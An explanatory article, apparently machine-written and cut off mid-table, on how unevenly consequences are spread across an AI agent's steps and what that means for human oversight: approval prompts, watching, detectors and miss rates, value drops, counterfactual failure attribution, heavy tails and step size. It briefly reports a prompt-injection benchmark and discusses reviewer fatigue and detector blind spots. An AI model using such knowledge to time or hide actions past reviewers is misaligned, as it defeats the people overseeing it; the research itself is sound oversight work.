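# How concentrated consequential decisions are in the trajectories of AI agents

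## AI agents, their trajectories and human oversight

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the results of earlier ones. A program that reads someone's code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again when they fail is an agent in this sense, while a chatbot that answers a question and stops is not. A single run of an agent can contain hundreds of decisions. Most of them may matter very little, since opening the wrong file, for example, usually wastes only a second or two, but a few can make the whole task fail or do irreparable damage. How much of a run a person needs to review depends partly on how unevenly the consequences are spread across its decisions.

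### What an agent is

The word "agent" has an older use in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Introduction* describes as teaching agents to solve tasks by trial and error. In that field, an agent is essentially its policy. A university course *Glossary* defines a policy as a mapping from states to the probabilities of each possible action, and the environment as the world the agent interacts with. For example, a policy for the video game Pong takes in the picture on the screen and returns the probabilities of moving the paddle up and down.

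Most agents that companies now sell are built around a large language model, which by itself can only take in text and produce more text, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code, called the scaffold or harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions at the top of each prompt. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email, the scaffold carries it out. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take such actions.

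The older terms "policy" and "state" also apply to language-model agents. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats an agent's policy as the joint product of the model and its scaffold, and the state as the task prompt plus everything that has happened so far. An error rate measured on such an agent therefore applies to that combination of model and scaffold, and the same model may behave differently in a different scaffold.

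### A run of ten steps

In Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an OpenAI engineer explains how the company's coding agent works. The scaffold sends the user's request to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the scaffold executes it, adds the output to the text so far and sends the whole lot back to the model, and this goes on until an answer comes back with no tool call in it. Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram, a picture of how a program's parts fit together, to the README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. The agent begins by printing the README. An imaginary version of the full run might go like this:

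1. Print the README.
2. List the project's folders.
3. Open the main program file.
4. Open one of two configuration files that list the program's parts. One is current, the other a leftover from last year.
5. Write a description of the diagram from that list.
6. Run a drawing program to turn the description into an image. The command fails, because the program is missing.
7. Download the drawing program from the internet and install it.
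8. Run it again. This time an image appears.
9. Insert the image into the README.
10. Publish the changed files on the project's public page.

Each line is a step, meaning one decision, and in this run a step is one tool call. The trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes it as

$$\tau_T = ((a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_T, o_T))$$

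where $a_i$ is the action at step $i$ and $o_i$ is what the environment returned. Here $T$ is 10, $a_6$ is the first drawing command and $o_6$ is the error message. The policy $\pi$ picks the next action given the task $x$ and the trajectory so far:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t)$$

Because the whole history goes into every choice, a wrong turn at step 4 can colour everything after it. The policy also gives probabilities, so the same request can produce a different trajectory tomorrow. (In reinforcement learning the record usually includes rewards as well, and NVIDIA's *Key Terminology* notes that many people use "rollout" and "trajectory" interchangeably.)

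Researchers choose how large a step is, and their choice changes the numbers a great deal. Ten tool calls might come to several thousand tokens but make up only one turn, the stretch from the user's message to the agent's reply. Bolin notes that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A statement that 5% of steps matter is almost meaningless without knowing whether the steps are tokens, tool calls or frames of a video game.

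The steps that decide whether an agent succeeds, the steps that can do lasting harm and the steps that a person would notice in time can be different. In the README run, step 4 decides whether the task succeeds. If the agent opens last year's file, the diagram will be wrong even if every later step goes smoothly. Steps 7 and 10 can do lasting harm. Step 7 runs a stranger's code on the developer's computer, and step 10 publishes files that anyone can copy before the developer takes them down. A person could tell that step 10 matters from the command alone, but step 4 looks just like steps 1 and 3.

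### Forms of human oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Every mechanism takes someone's time, and some also delay the work.

The most direct form of oversight is approval of each action. The scaffold stops before a tool call, shows it to the user and proceeds only if the user agrees. In the README run that would mean ten pauses, or six if the developer lets the agent read files without asking. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined, and noted that one coding task can set off dozens of requests. Four of the five harnesses tested for *Anatomy of an Agent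 Harness* (2026) wait indefinitely for an answer, so the run stops until the user responds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* complains that a developer cannot start a large task and walk away. For comparison, the operators surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) most often allowed their agents minutes to finish a request, though 17% had set no limit.

An early experiment shows how the human hours add up. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch every frame while an agent learned to play simple video games, and block any move that would cause what the researchers had decided to call a catastrophe. In Pong, this meant letting the paddle drift near the bottom of the screen. The person's decisions then served as training examples for a program that took over the blocking. They give the human time as

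$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocking program needs. With 0.8 seconds per observation, one catastrophic observation in 166 and 120 examples, the Pong supervisor spent about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, catastrophic attempts fell to about one in 100,000. Starting from that rate, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Nothing about the individual judgements gets harder in the second case. The person simply sits through far more harmless frames between one catastrophe and the next.

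When an agent asks a person for approval, recovering from the interruption may take longer than reading the request. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research on programmers interrupted by on-screen messages, who needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover when fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. People may also develop approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "yes" without reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this habit as a sign that approving each action individually is under strain.

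Developers have tried to cut the number of approval requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan before the agent starts, which replaces many small interruptions with one longer one. However, a plan for the README run would probably include "read the configuration and draw the diagram" but not the fact that there were two configuration files. Developers have also tried automating approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several subscription plans of its coding agent would send tool calls through an automated check, which blocks risky calls and allows the rest without a prompt.

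When a person watches an agent, the agent works without pausing and the person steps in on seeing something go wrong. This doesn't slow the agent down, but the person has to watch the whole run. According to Anthropic's measurements, the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds in early 2026, and the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily and found that staying felt like wasted time to them, but leaving broke their concentration. One participant caught an agent looking in the wrong folder, much the same mistake as the one at step 4, and stopped the run. But participants mostly found the running record of the agent's work illegible.

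An intervention can be short. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) recorded intervention times of 13.8 and 23.9 seconds for people working alongside web-browsing agents. Someone who has looked away needs longer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore separates the time until a person acknowledges an alert from the time until that person is competently in control, and counts the actions the agent takes in the meantime. Watching offers no protection if the task moves faster than a person can react.

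An agent can also stop of its own accord and ask. At step 4 it might ask which configuration file is current, and the developer could answer in five seconds. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to the interruption each question causes, the time each answer takes, and every period the task remains unfinished. Searching for the answer without help also carries a penalty, and may fail. An agent with other work can get on with it while the question is pending, but several agents may share one person. In the paper's example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day while another needs to know whether a coupon and a loyalty discount can be combined, and one of them has to wait. The weak point of this arrangement is that it relies on the agent to notice that it faces a choice worth asking about, so an agent that opens last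 year's file without noticing the other one will never ask.

Reviewing the log afterwards doesn't delay the agent, and the reviewer can choose when to do it, but there is a lot to read. Mitchell and colleagues list what a supervisor would have to follow: the model's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it gives them, its plans and changes of plan, and its exchanges with other components. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up on such information because they lacked time or were too fatigued, but they still wanted a permanent record.

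Checking only the finished product is quicker, but Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, stress that an agent's actions can have effects that never show up in the code it delivers. The installation at step 7, for example, does not appear in the README. And if no one can use the product until it has been reviewed, the delay returns. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of speed improvements that coding agents proposed to software projects, the median time to acceptance was 1.2 hours and the median time to rejection was 24.3 hours. Reviewers can still correct the wrong diagram after the product is in use, but they cannot recall files that strangers have already copied.

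### Base rates, false alarms and misses

Anyone who does not intend to read every step needs a way of choosing which ones to read. The chooser, or detector, might be a list of forbidden commands, a second AI model or the developer's own hunch. Three numbers describe how it performs. The base rate is the share of all steps that are of the kind one is looking for. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless steps that the detector flags. The miss rate, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous steps that it lets through. With invented counts for 10,000 tool calls:

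| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Let through | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate of dangerous steps is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The false-positive rate is 495 in 9,900, or 5%, and the miss rate is 20 in 100, or 20%. A reviewer now reads 575 steps instead of 10,000, but only 80 of them, about one in seven, are dangerous, because 5% of the 9,900 harmless steps is far more than 80% of the 100 dangerous ones. If the base rate drops to 0.1% and the detector stays the same, it catches 8 of 10 dangerous steps and raises about 500 false alarms. The reviewer then reads almost as many steps as before but finds a tenth as many dangerous ones.

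Adjusting a detector to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more of what it should catch, and vice versa. The blocking program that Saunders and colleagues trained scored each proposed move and blocked any move whose score exceeded a threshold. They could set the threshold very low at first, which caused many false alarms, and then raise it until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game. Raising it also increased the risk of letting a catastrophe through.

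Human reviewers also miss dangerous steps. If the reviewer in the table wrongly approves a quarter of the 80 dangerous steps that the detector flags, 60 dangerous steps out of 100 are stopped and 40 go ahead. That share of wrong approvals rises if the reviewer tires, which is why *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats oversight as a question of how to allocate limited human attention.

If only a few steps in a trajectory matter, the obvious way to spend that budget is to review only those steps. Whether this would work depends on three measurable facts: how much of the total consequence comes from those steps, whether the steps that ruin a task are also the ones that do lasting damage, and whether any sign identifies them in time to act.

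## When a decision is consequential and when consequences are concentrated

Reviewing only the steps that matter requires a measure of how much each step matters. Reinforcement learning has several, and researchers who study failing language-model agents have added others. These measures give similar results for most ordinary steps but differ on some that a reviewer would care about.

Most of them start from value, the expected outcome from a given point if the agent continues as usual. For a pass-or-fail task, this is the chance of success, so an agent that completes a task eight times in ten starts with a value of 0.80. Researchers write $V(s)$ for the value of a state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for the expected outcome if the agent takes action $a$ in that state and then continues as usual. $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes each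 one.

### Measuring the consequence of one step

The action gap is the difference in expected outcome between the best action in a state and an alternative. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) use the second-best action as the alternative and assume the agent acts optimally afterwards, because they want to know how easily a small estimation error would make an agent choose wrongly. For oversight, the worst action is often a better comparison. If two actions are equally good and a third wipes the disk, the gap to the second-best action is zero even though the agent could do serious harm.

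The gap also covers only a single departure from the best action, as *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out. Bellemare and colleagues give the example of an agent that can eat cake as often as it likes. Each slice is pleasant but has a 50% chance of putting the agent in a bad state permanently, with the numbers set so that eating once lowers the agent's overall return by a small amount $\epsilon$. An agent that eats every time loses $\epsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to the next step's reward relative to this one's. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, eating every time loses about 1.8 times as much as eating once.

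Another approach looks at all the available actions together. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, define the importance of a state as the variance of $Q(s,a)$ across actions, with equal weight on each:

$$SI(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a}\,[Q(s,a)]$$

They tested this on Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. Importance is high when the ball will fall unless the paddle moves, and low when the paddle is certain to hit the ball whatever the player does. They labeled the top 10% of states "critical", but they chose that cutoff themselves, so it isn't evidence that one state in ten matters.

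The variance of outcomes across actions can hide a danger when every action is weighted equally. Spielberg and Azaria (2022) give the example of a car on a straight, empty road in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*. Almost every action is harmless, so the variance is low, yet one sharp turn of the wheel would put the car into a wall. If 19 of 20 possible actions lead to an outcome of 1 and the other leads to 0, the variance is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 when half the actions are fatal. Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it. This helps when the driver is erratic, but if the driver never swerves, the weighted variance is zero even though the gap between the best and worst actions is still 1.

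The advantage is a score for the action the agent actually took:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An action's advantage is negative when the action is worse than what the agent does on average in that state. The value drop is the difference between the value just before a step and the value just after it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimate this drop for coding agents by restarting them many times from points inside a failed run. The counterfactual test checks whether correcting this step alone would have made the run succeed.

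The README run shows how these measures can diverge. Suppose that at step 4 the agent can open either the current configuration file, after which it succeeds 90% of the time, or last year's, after which it succeeds 10% of the time. Suppose also that, with the current file open, the agent fails only when the site offering the drawing program is down, which happens one day in ten. The table gives the measures for four situations, using equal weights for the variance.

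| Situation | Gap, best to worst | Variance | Advantage of the action taken | Value drop | Would another action have saved the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4: the agent picks a file at random and opens last year's | 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.40 | 0.40 | Yes, 9 times in 10 |
| Step 4: the agent always opens last year's file | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | Yes, 9 times in 10 |
| Step 7: the right file is open, but the download site is down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | No |
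| Step 8: the agent is drawing from last year's list and no action will help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

At step 8 the run is in a terrible state, but the decision doesn't matter because every action is equally bad, and it scores as inconsequential on all five measures. At step 7 the choice of action also makes no difference, because every way of downloading the program fails. The run still loses its entire chance of success at that step, and only the value drop captures this loss.

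An agent that always opens last year's file already has a value of 0.10 before step 4, because value takes the agent's habits into account, so the mistake produces no drop. A careful agent that opens the wrong file only once in twenty tries would start step 4 at 0.86 and lose 0.76 by making the same mistake. The value drop therefore shows where a run went worse than usual for the agent, but identifying what the agent usually gets wrong requires the action gap or a counterfactual test.

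All of these numbers also depend on which outcome is measured. If the outcome is a finished README, publishing the files at step 10 can only help, but if it is the developer's losses from a leaked password, step 10 may be the only step with a large gap.

### Testing whether a correction would have saved the run

Researchers define the counterfactual test in ways that give different answers. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action turns failure into success. They keep the earlier steps fixed and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, they take the earliest. Read literally, this definition counts even trivial early mistakes as decisive, because fixing a slip at step 2 produces a successful run if every later action is also made correct.

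*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the action at one step with the ideal one, then lets the same agents continue under their usual policies, which may lead to further errors. *ReCast* (2026) also re-executes the run from the corrected step. Both again choose the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed. Under this stricter definition, some failures have no decisive error, because two independent mistakes can each be enough to make the run fail. If the agent draws the wrong diagram and also deletes half of the README, the run still fails when only one of these mistakes is corrected.

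Re-running an agent that behaves randomly can also make a harmless step look decisive, a problem the definitions don't mention. Take a failed run that started with an 80% chance of success and whose first step didn't lower it. If someone re-runs the agent from that step without changing anything, it succeeds 80% of the time. The first step would then look decisive, though the agent did nothing wrong there. With three attempts, at least one succeeds 99% of the time. A fair test has to compare re-runs with the correction against re-runs without it.

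The number of attempts matters in practice. In *CausalFlow* (2026), Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues tried three replacements for each candidate step in failed runs, and held a step responsible if any of them made the run succeed. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), and in most of the repaired runs only one or two steps qualified. That looks like strong concentration within the runs they could repair. They re-executed the corrected run on only one of their four benchmarks, a set of short programming problems. On the other three, which covered arithmetic, web search and medical browsing, they predicted the outcome instead. More than half the failures had no successful repair, so we can infer little about how concentrated responsibility was in those.

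In many studies, a person or a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure, without re-running the agent to check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this approach cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. Xia and colleagues' method is an example, since its judge reasons about the log rather than re-running the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the agent and its environment to the moment in question, change only the supposed cause, and continue the run from there.

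Restoring the moment exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each state several times. The copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grades matched throughout, so checking only whether the task passed would not have revealed the problem.

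### Mistakes and high stakes

A large action gap shows that much depended on a step, but not whether the step was wrong, because the gap is the same whether the agent chose well or badly. An agent that pays a $40,000 invoice to the right account has made no mistake, even though much depended on the choice. An agent can also make a mistake of no consequence, such as misspelling a word in a comment that no program reads.

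Zhang and colleagues note that an agent's run may contain many mistakes that do not lead to failure. *ReCast* likewise states that the steps it does not pick as the root cause may still contain errors. Local errors, meaning mistaken steps whether or not they affect the outcome, could therefore be spread evenly over a run even when a single step decided the result.

Mistakes may also be less likely where they do more harm. According to *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), a larger action gap makes a wrong choice more harmful but also makes the right choice easier to recognise, so mistakes are more likely where the gap is small and they do less harm. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of the steps where an error lowers its chance of success by 0.50, and on 20% of those where an error lowers it by 0.05. Both kinds of step then lower its chance of success by 0.01 on average. If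 they were equally common, half of the expected loss would come from choices that don't seem critical. Agents that estimate $Q$ and pick the action with the highest estimate tend to make fewer mistakes where the gap is large, but a large gap doesn't protect an agent that lacks the relevant fact, as with the two configuration files.

The distinction affects what a reviewer reads. A reviewer looking for mistakes will spend time on the misspelled comment, while one looking for high-stakes decisions will stop the agent before a payment that turns out to be correct. Stopping it may still be worthwhile, because the reviewer didn't know beforehand that the payment was correct.

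### The drops in a run add up

Value drops have a convenient property that the other measures lack. Write $V_0$ for the value at the start, $V_t$ for the value after step $t$, and $\Delta_t = V_{t-1} - V_t$ for the drop at step $t$. In the sum of all the drops, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t = (V_0 - V_1) + (V_1 - V_2) + \dots + (V_{T-1} - V_T) = V_0 - V_T$$

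The final value $V_T$ is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The drops in any run therefore add up to its starting value minus its outcome. In a failed run that starts at 0.80, the drops add up to 0.80, and dividing each drop by that total gives what Shen and colleagues call the step's responsibility share. In a successful run from the same start, the drops add up to −0.20.

Here are two failed runs that both start at 0.80. A step is one tool call.

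| Step | Sudden run: drop | Sudden run: value after | Gradual run: drop | Gradual run: value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0 | – | – |

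In the sudden run, step 4 carries 0.48 of the 0.80 loss, or 60%, while every step in the gradual run carries 12.5%. A reviewer who could stop the agent at only one step would clearly choose step 4 in the sudden run but would have no good choice in the gradual run. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step carries at least half the loss and erosion otherwise, so the sudden run is a cliff.

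A step's share of the loss is harder to interpret when a run partly recovers. Suppose the value goes from 0.80 to 0.50, back up to 0.70 and then to 0. The final drop of 0.70 is 87.5% of the net loss, but only 70% of the run's total falls, which add up to 1.00. Shen and colleagues use the total falls to decide between cliff and erosion. If they used the net loss, a run that climbed from 0.80 to 0.95 before falling to 0 in one step would have 119% of its loss attributed to that step.

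Noise is another difficulty. The chance of success can't be observed directly, so Shen and colleagues estimate it from the share of restarts that succeed. Even with 32 restarts, an estimate is typically off by about 0.08. A chance that stays level will therefore appear to wobble, and each downward wobble counts as a fall. These false falls inflate the total and can make a cliff look like erosion. To guard against this, they fit a curve that can only fall or stay level, which also flattens real recoveries.

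A large drop is not necessarily the agent's doing. In a deterministic environment, where the same action always has the same result, the value drop is just the advantage with its sign reversed. When the environment is random this no longer holds. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, compare two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. Their choices of numbers were equally good, so the difference between them is luck. Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player and give that player an advantage of its own, $B_t$. For a pass-or-fail task with outcome $Y$ this gives

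$$Y = V_0 + \sum_{t}(A_t + B_t)$$

where the $A_t$ are the effects of the agent's actions (skill) and the $B_t$ those of the environment (luck). The failed download in the README run has $A = 0$ and $B = -0.90$. Blocking the agent's action there would not have helped, although a person might have found the program elsewhere. Agents that browse live websites or deal with customers meet far more luck of this kind than an agent working on a sealed copy of some code.

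### Top shares and heavy tails

The simplest measure of concentration is a top share, the part of the total that the largest few steps account for. In the sudden run, the largest of the nine steps accounts for 60%, the largest two for 79% and the largest three for 89%. Plotting the cumulative share against the fraction of steps gives a Lorenz curve, which economists use for income and wealth. Economists usually start with the poorest people, but here it is easier to start with the largest steps. The gradual run gives a straight line because every step accounts for the same share of the loss. The sudden run gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

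People often describe concentration with the "80/20 rule", under which 20% of the cases produce 80% of the total. The rule comes from the Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of cases larger than $x$ is $(x/x_{\min})^{-a}$, where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest possible value. A smaller exponent $a$ means more very large cases. For $a$ above 1, the cases larger than $x$ hold a share $(x/x_{\min})^{-(a-1)}$ of the total. Combining the two expressions to get rid of $x$ gives the share held by the top fraction $q$:

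$$\text{top share} = q^{\,1-1/a}$$

Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives the same formula with an exponent one larger than $a$. It gives these shares:

| Exponent $a$ | Share of the top 20% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 34% | 5% |

The 80/20 rule holds for a Pareto distribution only when its exponent $a$ is about 1.16. If harm from an agent's steps followed that distribution, reviewing the worst 1% of steps would cover more than half of the harm. At $a = 2$, it would cover a tenth.

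The formula fails when $a$ is 1 or less, because the average no longer settles as data accumulate. Newman estimates that $a$ is about 0.8 for the severity of wars. In those data, which cover 119 wars, the First World War had 142 battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved. The worst war, between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s, had 382. An average taken before that war would have been a poor guide to the average after it.

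Distributions like these have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes a "principle of a single big jump". If two heavy-tailed losses add up to an unusually large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. With sufficiently light tails, two losses that add up to a very large sum will be about the same size.

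A chance of success cannot be heavy-tailed under the strict mathematical definition. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) calls a quantity $X$ heavy-tailed if the average of $e^{tX}$ is infinite for every positive $t$, and notes that anything with an upper limit is light-tailed. A value drop never exceeds 1, because a step can at most reduce an agent's chance of success to zero. Most of a run's chance can still disappear in one step, as it did in the sudden run. But no failed run can outweigh a thousand others, since each loses at most one task.

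The size of a harm has no such limit. Deleting one customer database may do more damage than wasting ten thousand afternoons. Real losses do have a ceiling, because a company can only lose what it has, but that ceiling may be so far above the usual loss that it has no effect on the data collected so far. This makes a clean record less reassuring, because the worst harm to expect grows with the number of steps. In a Pareto distribution, the largest value expected among $n$ cases grows roughly as $n^{1/a}$. At $a = 1.16$, if an agent takes ten times as many steps, its worst step should be about seven times as bad.

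Data are needed to tell whether the harms done by agents follow a Pareto distribution. Newman warns that many lopsided quantities don't, including the sizes of American wildfires, which range over a factor of about a million, but with fewer very large fires than the formula predicts. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) adds that figures calculated from an assumed law may fit the data much worse than direct tests of the law suggest. With a list of actual losses, it is safer to add up the largest 1% than to estimate an exponent and use the formula.

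### Rare steps, hard tasks and hindsight

Consequential decisions can be rare without consequences being concentrated in them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, each of which wastes 10 cents, and one of them also causes $50 of damage. That step accounts for under 5% of the total cost. If it causes $50,000 of damage instead, it accounts for 98%. A low base rate therefore doesn't show that the rare steps account for most of the cost. Consequences can also be concentrated in cases that aren't rare, since under the 80/20 rule one case in five belongs to the group that produces 80% of the effect.

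Consequences can also be concentrated in a few tasks rather than in a few steps of each run. Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 programming tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. The agent failed in about 32% of all runs, so those 28 tasks, 19% of the total, account for roughly 58% of the failures. When an agent never succeeds at a task, its chance of success is close to zero from the start, so no later step can lower it much. Looking for the fatal step in such a run is a waste of a reviewer's time. It would be better not to give the agent the task, or to give it to a stronger agent.

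A concentration across runs may reflect which runs someone chose to collect, so a large share of outcomes means little until it is compared with the share of opportunities. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which malicious instructions reach an agent either in the response of an online service or through something stored locally, such as a file. Service responses carried the instructions in 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack worked, but also in 84.6% of the benchmark's labelled tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so there was no clear difference in either direction. The high share of successful attacks is therefore not enough reason to concentrate oversight on service responses.

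Any share calculated from a finished run measures concentration in hindsight, which can differ from how the risk was spread beforehand. If a task has 100 steps, each with the same 1% chance of ruining it beyond repair, the agent succeeds 37% of the time, and a single step does the damage in every failed run. The consequences are then completely concentrated in hindsight, even though every step carried the same risk beforehand. A reviewer who can check only ten steps will catch about a tenth of the ruinous ones.

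The hindsight top share is therefore an upper limit for methods that pick steps in advance. If the worst 1% of steps account for half of the harm, no method that picks 1% of steps in advance can cover more than half. How close a method comes to this limit depends on whether consequential steps look different from other steps when the agent takes them.

### How the size of a step changes the result

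Dividing the same run into smaller steps can make its consequences look more concentrated. Suppose each of the eight tool calls in the gradual run has 100 tokens, and the value falls at only one token in each call, such as the one that names the wrong file. The loss is spread evenly across the tool calls, but all of it occurs at 8 of the 800 tokens. A researcher who counts each token as a step could correctly report that 1% of the steps account for all of the loss.

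Suppose every step is split into the same number of smaller steps, none of which raises the value. The top share for a given fraction of steps, such as the top 1%, then rises or stays the same. The small steps inside the old top steps are still that fraction of all steps and carry the same loss, so the share rises if any other selection of the same size carries more. The share of the single largest step falls or stays the same, because splitting a step can divide its loss but never add to it.

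The action gap shrinks too when the agent acts more often. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, consider an agent that makes 50 decisions a second instead of 10. It holds each action for a fifth as long, so each action has about a fifth of the effect. They prove that, for a time step of length $\delta t$ and under certain smoothness conditions,

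$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(\delta t)$$

where $O(\delta t)$ is a difference that shrinks at least in proportion to $\delta t$. As the steps become infinitely short, no individual action matters at all. Bellemare and colleagues ran into something close to this with a simulated bicycle that an agent had to balance and steer to a goal one kilometre away. With a decision every hundredth of a second, a successful ride took 50,000 steps or more, and each contributed very little. It would be absurd to conclude that steering a bicycle doesn't matter.

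Dividing by the length of the step solves much of this problem. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the rescaled advantage,

$$\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\delta t}$$

does not vanish as the steps get shorter. It measures how fast an action gains or loses value, per second rather than per decision. Comparing a car that chooses ten times a second with a coding agent that makes a tool call every half minute requires something of this kind, or else a fixed window of time for both.

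The smoothness conditions matter because some actions can't be divided into smaller ones. Turning a steering wheel for a hundredth of a second does a tenth as much as turning it for a tenth of a second, but an email is either sent or not, so the action gap for pressing "send" does not shrink when the agent makes decisions more often. Much of what language-model agents do is similarly abrupt. Smaller steps therefore leave the important drops as large as before and add many more steps that do nothing.

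Dividing a run into smaller steps doesn't necessarily reduce a reviewer's work. A reviewer who learns that one token in a command was harmful still has to read the whole command, and perhaps the file it refers to, to see why. For estimating how much work oversight takes, the natural step is the smallest piece of a run that a person can judge separately. For most agents today, that is probably a tool call.

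## How often the choice of action matters in reinforcement learning

Researchers can test how many of an agent's decisions matter by replacing some of them and measuring how much reward the agent loses. They ran most experiments of this kind between 2020 and 2024, on small agents that played games or controlled simulated robots. In the broadest set, they could replace between 1% and 78% of an agent's decisions with little loss of reward, depending on the game. That share also depends heavily on what replaces the agent's choice.

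### Replacing decisions with a default action

In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues conjectured that only a small subset of the decisions in a run does better than a simple default action. Their main default was to repeat the previous action, which for a walking agent means continuing in the same direction.

To rank the states, Pouget and colleagues borrowed fault localisation, which programmers use to find bugs. A fault-localisation tool runs a program on many tests, records which lines ran in each, and flags lines that ran mostly in failed tests as likely to contain the bug. Pouget and colleagues ran each agent many times and, in every run, replaced its action with the default in a random selection of the states it visited (about 20% in most environments). A run passed if it earned more than a set reward. For each state, they then counted passes and failures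 with the agent's own action and with the default. For example, a state ranks high if the agent passes 80 of the 100 runs in which it keeps its own action there but only 30 of the 100 in which it takes the default, and low if it passes about 55 either way.

They tested the ranking by building pruned agents, which choose their own action in the top-ranked states and take the default action in all others. The table shows how much could be pruned. A step is one action, such as a turn in MiniGrid (a small maze), a push in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) or a joystick move in the Atari games. For Atari, 0% of the reward is the score from random play.

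| Environment | States where the agent must keep its own choice, for 90% of the reward | Steps replaced, for 90% of the reward | Steps replaced, for 50% of the reward |
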